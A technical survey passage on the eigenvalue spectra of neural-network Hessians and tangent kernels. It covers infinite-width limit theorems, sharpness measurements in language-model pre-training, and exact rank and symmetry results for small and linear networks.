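Architecture, data and width are the same in every row, so they alone cannot determine whether the kernel moves; the learning rate and optimiser also matter. The eigenvector of the outlier that appears at the large learning rate aligns with the structure of the labels, which suggests the network has learned the relevant direction. Heavy tails are a less reliable sign of this, because Wang and colleagues found them without good generalisation in other experiments.

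Two theorems address the unchanged spectra, for networks in which only the first layer learns. One covers any fixed number of steps with a learning rate of order one. The kernel's change then vanishes in spectral norm, so every eigenvalue is unchanged in the limit. But the network has learned almost nothing by that point. The loss is an average over N examples, and the kernel's eigenvalues stay bounded with the centred activation used here, so each step reduces the error by only about 1/N of its size.

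The other theorem covers all of training, with learning rates up to order N, provided the hidden layer's width is a large enough multiple of the input dimension. It bounds the Frobenius norm of the kernel's change by a constant K. The squared shifts of the N eigenvalues therefore add up to at most K², so the root mean square shift is at most K/√N. The bulk cannot move in the limit, but a single eigenvalue could still shift by as much as K. The proof therefore does not rule out a new outlier, and outliers are the part of the spectrum that affects the sharpness.

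### Limit theorems for moving features

*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks under μP keep learning features even at infinite width. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) lists several theories of this limit, including Tensor Programs, which identify the right scaling; equations for the distribution of weights in two-layer networks; and dynamical mean-field theory, which describes how kernels evolve.

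For squared loss, a theory that predicts the kernel also predicts the non-zero eigenvalues of G. It does not yet predict the Hessian's spectrum, because R has a finite spectral norm until the errors vanish.

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) calculates the spectra of hidden weight matrices rather than of the Hessian. Under μP, each training example in each gradient step adds a rank-one matrix to the random starting weights. If the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed as the width grows, these additions cannot change the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. Once they are strong enough, they can push singular values out of the bulk, and the theory predicts when this happens and where the outliers go. The calculation is harder than the usual one for a random matrix with a few added directions, because the directions that training adds depend on the random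 starting weights.

In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the bulk stayed in place and the outliers moved almost identically at widths of 256 and 2,048. Lauditi and colleagues also find that, in deep linear networks under μP, the leading eigenvalue of the tangent kernel grows towards the edge of stability at a rate that hardly depends on width. In the NTK parametrisation, the outliers depend strongly on width even though they converge to a limit. Training reshapes the bulk itself in tasks with very many outputs, such as ImageNet classification and language modelling, so a fixed bulk with a few outliers no longer describes the spectrum.

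Finite networks seem to follow the μP limit fairly well. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) cites observations that the limit closely matches finite networks, including their gradient and Hessian statistics, over long periods of training. In Noci and colleagues' results, however, the loss and the kernel drifted away from their wide-network values, though the sharpness did not.

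### Measurements on language models

Language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The relevant sharpness is then the top eigenvalue of a correspondingly rescaled Hessian. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, give its ceiling as

(2/η − w)(1 + β)/(1 − β),

where w is the strength of weight decay and β is the momentum parameter. With β = 0.9 and little weight decay, this is about 38/η.

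For their largest model, Kalra and colleagues measure the critical sharpness instead of computing eigenvalues. They increase the size of a proposed update until the loss starts to rise, then divide 2 by the learning rate at which this happens. The search takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In OLMo-2, which has 7 billion parameters, the critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of training and then rose until the end.

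That rise does not show that the curvature would have kept growing at a constant learning rate, because OLMo-2's learning rate falls after a short warm-up. This raises the stability ceiling, and Kalra and colleagues expected the sharpness to rise with it. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues with weights that depend on the gradient, so it can be well below the largest eigenvalue. In a small image classifier trained on full batches, the critical sharpness stayed nearly flat while the largest eigenvalue climbed, then jumped to the ceiling. The critical sharpness is therefore better evidence of the direction of the change in OLMo-2 than of its size.

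Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, computed the top Hessian eigenvalues of models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The sharpness was very low at initialisation, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with progressive sharpening, but in OLMo-2 a long rise follows the early fall. Their curves show the ordinary Hessian, while their stability condition uses the rescaled one, so the curves alone don't show how close training was to the edge of stability. The early fall is still consistent with their finding that the loss spiked and plateaued in runs with only 16 warm-up steps.

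Cai and colleagues tested stability more directly, in models with up to 787 million parameters. At a given point in training, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, removed the effect of negative curvature and varied the learning rate. In one example, training on the approximation remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. They found a similar transition at most of the points they tested. The edge of stability disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, for instance after its final decay, or when the batch size fell below a threshold.

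They removed negative curvature because it makes a quadratic loss diverge at every learning rate. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −μ, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ημ, which is always above 1. Only R can produce negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature in all their pre-training runs, so R was not negligible in these models.

The edge of stability has a different meaning under the Muon optimiser, which replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all approximately equal. On a one-dimensional quadratic, ordinary gradient descent with learning rate 2/λ exactly reverses its last step and leaves the loss unchanged. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two effects do not occur together under Muon. In models with 22 million to 1 billion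 parameters, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off, but successive updates were far from exact reversals.

### How long the fixed kernel lasts

The linear model shows how long the fixed-kernel prediction holds. The conserved quantity is the same for any loss, so the kernel has always grown by 10% once the output reaches 0.46√n/c. In the NTK parametrisation with n = 1,000, this output is about 14.5. With squared loss and a target of 1, the output stays far below this, and the kernel ends only 0.05% above its initial value.

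With cross-entropy, the output grows without limit, but only logarithmically in time. If one unit of time is roughly how long the output takes to reach 1, then for one example and two classes it takes about a million units to reach 14.5. By then the loss's curvature p(1 − p) is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the error in the kernel hardly affects the sharpness. In the mean-field scaling, the kernel has already grown by 10% when the output reaches 0.46, after about half a unit, at any width.

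These times assume steps small enough for training to approximate gradient flow. The large steps that Lewkowycz and colleagues studied can change the kernel much sooner. This is also an easy case because it has a single example and one hidden layer, and Cohen and colleagues saw more sharpening with more data and in deeper networks.

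## Exact spectra of finite networks as a check on the limits

Mathematicians can calculate parts of the Hessian spectrum exactly at finite width for some networks, which are either linear or symmetric enough to determine how many eigenvalues coincide. These networks are simpler than the ones people use in practice, but any explanation of the bulk or the outliers that relies on infinite width should still agree with the exact results.

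### Counting the zero eigenvalues

The earlier count of P − NC zero eigenvalues explains the bulk only if P exceeds NC. For linear networks, *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* gives a count that stops depending on the number of examples once the examples span the input space.

The output of a linear network with L layers is W_L⋯W₁x, so it depends on the weights only through the product of the matrices. Let r be the number of dimensions the inputs span, and let q be the smallest of r, C and the hidden widths. If every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, as random matrices do, then

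rank(G) = q(r + C − q).

This is the number of independent ways to change a C × r matrix while keeping its rank at q. If no hidden layer is narrower than both r and C, it equals Cr.

In a linear network, R depends on the data only through the average product of errors and inputs. It therefore vanishes at the least-squares solution even if the individual errors are large. At random initialisation, with M hidden units in total, the rank of the full Hessian is

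rank(H) = q(2M + r + C) − Lq².

The paper proves an upper bound that is larger by q² when there is no bottleneck. The formula is empirical, but it matched exact numerical ranks across widths, depths and loss functions.

A network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, and ten outputs has 2,720 parameters. G has rank 640 and H has rank 1,440, so 1,280 of H's eigenvalues are zero. With 1,000 examples, NC is 10,000, which exceeds the number of parameters, so the older count does not guarantee any zero eigenvalues.

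We can also use the formula to test the claim that the spectrum collapses to a spike at zero. With 64 inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of n units, the share of non-zero eigenvalues is 26% at n = 100, 3.8% at 1,000 and 0.4% at 10,000, regardless of the number of examples. So the collapse doesn't require a fixed dataset in linear networks. The earlier bound on the rank of R, 2(L − 1)nNC, has the right power of n, but in a linear network q takes the place of NC.

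In the example, the ranks of G and R add up to 1,540, which is 100 more than the rank of H, so their ranges share at most 100 dimensions. The paper relates this to the asymptotic orthogonality result of Jacot and colleagues, but a small overlap does not imply that the ranges are orthogonal. For instance, in the two-layer linear model with one training example, the overlap has only one dimension but includes the whole range of G.

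Non-linear networks have many tiny eigenvalues where linear ones have exact zeros. In a tanh network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, the linear formula still predicted where the spectrum dropped to these tiny values. For a ReLU network of the same size, keeping only as many eigenvectors as the formula allows reproduced H to within 0.002%. This error depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, so it is weaker evidence for the exact cut-off than the visible drop in the tanh spectrum. The formula also accounts for the roughly 900 directions of high curvature that Kühn and Rosenow found on CIFAR-10, since their network had 100 dominant input directions for each of nine independent outputs.

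For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that G has at least one zero eigenvalue per active unit, under a mild condition on the data. The zeros arise because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The paper contrasts this result with Pennington and Worah's finding that the Fisher matrix is generically non-degenerate, but both can be true. Only n of the 2n² eigenvalues need be zero, which is 0.05% of the spectrum at n = 1,000, and this fraction vanishes in the limiting density.

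### The eigenvalues of a linear network

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* calculates the eigenvalues themselves for squared loss. Its exact results require whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction, so their second-moment matrix is a constant c times the identity. For two layers, the eigenvalues of G are then

c(σᵢ² + τⱼ²),

where σᵢ is a singular value of the first weight matrix and τⱼ one of the second. Changing the first matrix contributes the τ term, because the second matrix passes that change on to the output, and changing the second matrix contributes the σ term. If the inputs are not whitened, the formula becomes an upper bound, with c the largest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix.

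The pairs have to include singular values of zero, since zero plus a positive number is positive. The paper's count omits these pairs. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, it gives at most 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, while the rank formula gives 7,840.

The sums provide a finite-width check on the tangent kernel. In the NTK parametrisation, the squared singular values of both random matrices, with prefactors included, tend to the same number as the width grows. In the limit, all non-zero eigenvalues of G are therefore equal, so whitened data produce no outliers. At finite width, the singular values spread out according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 64 inputs, ten outputs and the eigenvalues scaled so that their limit is 2, they range from about 1.37 to 2.78 at a width of 1,000 and from 1.78 to 2.23 at 10,000. The limit underestimates the top eigenvalue by 28%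 at the smaller width and by 10% at the larger.

For deeper networks the paper assumes balanced layers, meaning that neighbouring layers have the same non-zero singular values and matching singular directions. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this balance in a linear network. Each pair of singular values then gives the eigenvalue

c(σᵢ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + σᵢ²⁽ᴸ⁻²⁾σⱼ² + … + σⱼ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾),

with one term for each layer.

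At the least-squares solution, the labels determine the singular values. Suppose each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The second-moment matrix of the labels is then diagonal, and its entries are the shares of examples in each class. If the inputs predict the labels exactly, the sharpness is

L c^(1/L) α^(1 − 1/L),

where α is the largest class share. Otherwise this is an upper bound. With four layers, c = 1 and ten equal classes, the sharpness is 0.71. If one class contains half the examples, it is 2.38. The width does not appear, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than the number of classes.

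Further experiments dropped the assumptions one at a time. With a standard unbalanced initialisation, the final sharpness still rose with the largest class share. A tanh network with an unbalanced start showed a similar trend, with somewhat different values. With raw, unwhitened inputs, the sharpness no longer varied consistently with the class share. This failure matters more than the success with tanh, because most practitioners do not whiten their data. The formula also makes sharpness independent of the number of examples, whereas Cohen and colleagues saw stronger sharpening with larger training sets.

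### Depth or data

*Depth, Not Data* argues that a gap between large and small eigenvalues can arise without any imbalance in the data. It studies balanced linear networks with whitened inputs and a target map of rank r whose non-zero singular values are all equal. After training, the non-zero eigenvalues form two groups, and the r² eigenvalues in one group are each L times as large as those in the other.

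In one simulation of a network with three layers, ten inputs, sixteen outputs and r = 4, there were 16 large eigenvalues and 72 small ones, and the large ones were about 3 times the size of the small ones. With tanh after every layer, this ratio still followed the depth in networks of two to seven layers.

This result follows from the formula for balanced layers. If both singular values in a pair equal μ, all L terms are equal and sum to Lcμ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾. If one of them is zero, only one term remains. So the two papers do not conflict. Depth determines how many terms can add up, and the data determine the size of each term and how many pairs have two non-zero singular values.

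The following table applies the formula to a four-layer network with 64 whitened inputs, c = 1 and ten classes that the inputs predict exactly.

| Pair of directions | Number | Ten equal classes | One class with half the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class with itself | 1 | 0.71 | 2.38 |
| Largest class with another class | 18 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Other classes among themselves | 81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
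| Largest class with an unused input direction | 54 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Another class with an unused input direction | 486 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

With classes of equal size, the eigenvalues fall at two levels, one four times the other. With one dominant class, they fall at five levels, and some eigenvalues from the upper group are smaller than some from the lower group. The groups stay separate only if the largest class is less than L^(L/(L − 1)) times the size of the smallest, where L is the number of layers. That factor is 4 for two layers, 6.3 for four and 9.7 for seven.

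Depth explains less of the sharpness on raw data. For balanced networks at the least-squares solution, the July 2026 paper bounds the sharpness between cσ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ and L times that value, where σ is the largest singular value of a layer. The sharpness was close to the upper bound on whitened data and close to the lower bound, which lacks the factor L, on the original image data. This is probably because the fitted map gives little weight to the directions in which raw images vary most, so the layers above the first add little curvature there.

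The factor L also disappears within a single layer. In the balanced model with equal singular values, each layer's diagonal block of G has a top eigenvalue of cμ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, and the L-fold increase comes from the interaction between layers. An earlier analysis that kept only the diagonal blocks gave the sharpness of a two-layer network as the larger of σ₁² and τ₁², but the correct value is their sum. Experimenters also find outliers in the Hessians of individual layers, so depth cannot be the only source of outliers.

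### Outliers by class, curvature by layer

Measurements on trained classifiers show two more patterns that these theories should match. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure*, grouped the gradients in G by the example's class and the output they belong to. The outliers come more from the averages of these groups than from the spread within them. With C classes there are C² groups, which is also the number of large eigenvalues in the linear model with equal classes. But measured spectra usually have about C outliers, so for ten classes the linear model gives 100 large eigenvalues where about ten are expected.

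The curvature within each layer suggests what happens to the other 90. In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) conjectured that a layer's block of the Hessian is approximately a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. The Kronecker product of A and B replaces each entry a of A with the block aB, and its eigenvalues are the products of each eigenvalue of A with each eigenvalue of B. In the conjecture, one matrix describes how the loss curves with the layer's outputs, and the other is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs.

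The Kronecker factorization is exact in a linear network with squared loss, because the same weights carry every example to the output. In a non-linear network, the slopes differ between examples, so its Hessian is an average of many Kronecker products. The conjecture is that this average is close to the Kronecker product of the two factors' averages.

ReLU units never output negative values, so the inputs to the next layer have a large mean, and their second-moment matrix has one dominant eigenvalue. The Kronecker product of this matrix with a matrix of rank C has C large eigenvalues. Karakida and colleagues derived the same number from the average gradients, apart from the one that softmax removes. Whitened data have no dominant direction, so the linear model does not produce outliers in this way. The usual number of outliers therefore suggests that they come from the mean of the layer's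 inputs, although depth and class shares can affect their size.

### A nearby symmetric Hessian

Arjevani traces the clusters to symmetry. If swapping any two coordinates leaves a symmetric n × n matrix unchanged, the matrix has the same form as the Gram matrix of Karakida and colleagues, with one separate eigenvalue and n − 1 equal ones. A small change to the entries spreads the equal eigenvalues into a cluster. Arjevani looks for such symmetries in the Hessian itself, first in a modified problem and then in the original one.

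A small example is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of two units, trained on two Gaussian clouds in the plane. Without output biases, it has 16 parameters. At the minima that training found, ten eigenvalues are zero and symmetry forces the other six into three equal pairs. With the two output biases, the network has 18 parameters and 12 zero eigenvalues. One pair remains and the other two split. Raising both biases equally leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so that direction only adds a zero. The other bias direction adds one dimension, so it can change at most one eigenvalue in each pair.

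The Hessian at these minima can have the symmetry even when the weights do not. In this example, the derivatives of the output stay the same if one swaps the two input coordinates along with the matching columns of the change in the first weight matrix. Swapping the coordinates also leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the Hessian has the symmetry.

For classification with k classes, Arjevani places Gaussian clouds at random centres in k dimensions and uses two hidden layers of 2k units each. The symmetric version moves the centres to the nearest set of perpendicular unit vectors, which makes the classes interchangeable. At the minima studied, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero as k grows, or 29 of 1,800 for 15 classes. Returning to the random centres splits a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues into k − 1 outliers. This gives 14 outliers for 15 classes, in agreement with the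 corrected softmax count of C − 1.

The symmetric version, which has perpendicular centres, isn't always close to the original, which has random ones. The singular values of a square matrix of random centres range from near 0 to near 2, while those of the perpendicular centres all equal 1. The difference between the two matrices therefore has a norm of nearly 1. A perturbation bound based on this distance alone could be too weak to prove that the clusters are separate, even though they are clearly visible in Arjevani's numerical spectrum for 15 classes.

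### Zeros that more data do not remove

The large null space remains even with unlimited data. In Arjevani's regression problem, the inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, the target is the sum of the positive parts of the input's coordinates, and the network has two hidden layers of d ReLU units. At the global minima studied, the Hessian of the expected loss has at least d(d + 2) zero eigenvalues. For d = 10, at least 120 of the 231 eigenvalues are zero.

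Much of this null space comes from units that are always active. If all weights and biases into the second hidden layer are positive, its ReLU units stay active, so the layer is linear. Changes to its incoming weights then leave the network's function unchanged whenever the output weights cancel them. This is the same redundancy that the rank formulas count in linear networks. Replacing ReLU with GELU removes these exact zero eigenvalues, because GELU is curved even for positive inputs.

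At random initialisation, Arjevani averages the Hessian over the starting weights. When the hidden layers have h units, symmetry gives this average at least (h − 1)² equal eigenvalues of size at most order 1/h. Markov's inequality then shows that almost all eigenvalues of a single random Hessian are small when h is large. Karakida and colleagues also used this inequality to limit the number of large eigenvalues. Arjevani's explanation of the bulk therefore needs a wide-network limit, although the results at the minima do not.

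### What the objections rule out

Arjevani's small networks are a strong objection to any random-matrix model that attributes the whole pattern to noise, since an 18 × 18 matrix is too small for an asymptotic law to apply. Such a model also doesn't explain why a particular minimum has particular clusters. But random-matrix theory can include structural zeros, as Benigni and Paquette's result for a quadratic activation does. Symmetry determines how many eigenvalues must coincide, but finding their positions requires a separate calculation.

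G can still account for the null directions of H when examples outnumber parameters. The objection that the bound NC on the rank of G becomes useless in this case applies only to arguments that rely on the bound. In Arjevani's regression problem, moving along the null directions at the minima does not change any output to first order, so these directions also lie in the null space of G. At these minima H equals G, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the output averages to zero for each input. The same is true in the Gaussian classification problems, even though individual errors remain.

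The objection is stronger away from minima. In the regression problem with d = 10 and positive second-layer weights and biases, the theorem gives 120 zero eigenvalues for G but only 90 for H. Using G alone could therefore overestimate the number of zeros in the spectrum of H whenever R matters.

Arjevani also points out that the regression problem has one output but a number of outliers proportional to d, so the number of classes can't explain them. The tangent kernel can explain them, because Takeuchi and colleagues found that its eigenvalues for Gaussian inputs form levels of one, d and about d²/2. Their kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, so rotating all inputs together leaves it unchanged, and this symmetry forces the eigenvalues within each level to be equal. Arjevani's regression Hessian has groups of similar sizes, from single eigenvalues to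 groups of d − 1 and about d²/2, so the kernel and symmetry explanations support each other on this problem.

The exact multiplicities also depend on how one measures distance in parameter space. Rescaling some of the parameters, as when switching between the two parametrisations, changes the non-zero eigenvalues but never the number of zeros. A symmetry forces equal eigenvalues only if it preserves the chosen distance. For a network trained on MNIST, Arjevani found that the eigenvalues formed narrow bands with a distance adapted to the ten classes, but looser clusters with the Euclidean distance. The class symmetry was only approximate, and for the last two layers Arjevani fitted a change of coordinates to improve it. The bands are therefore weaker evidence than the exact results for Gaussian data.

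A ReLU Hessian measured by automatic differentiation can differ from the Hessian of the expected loss even with unlimited data, unless the errors average to zero for each input. Automatic differentiation sets the second derivative of ReLU to zero everywhere, but averaging over data smooths out the kink. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian, the average of ReLU(x − w) has a second derivative of 0.40 at w = 0, while averaging the automatic second derivatives gives 0. The missing curvature is entirely in R, because G contains only first derivatives.
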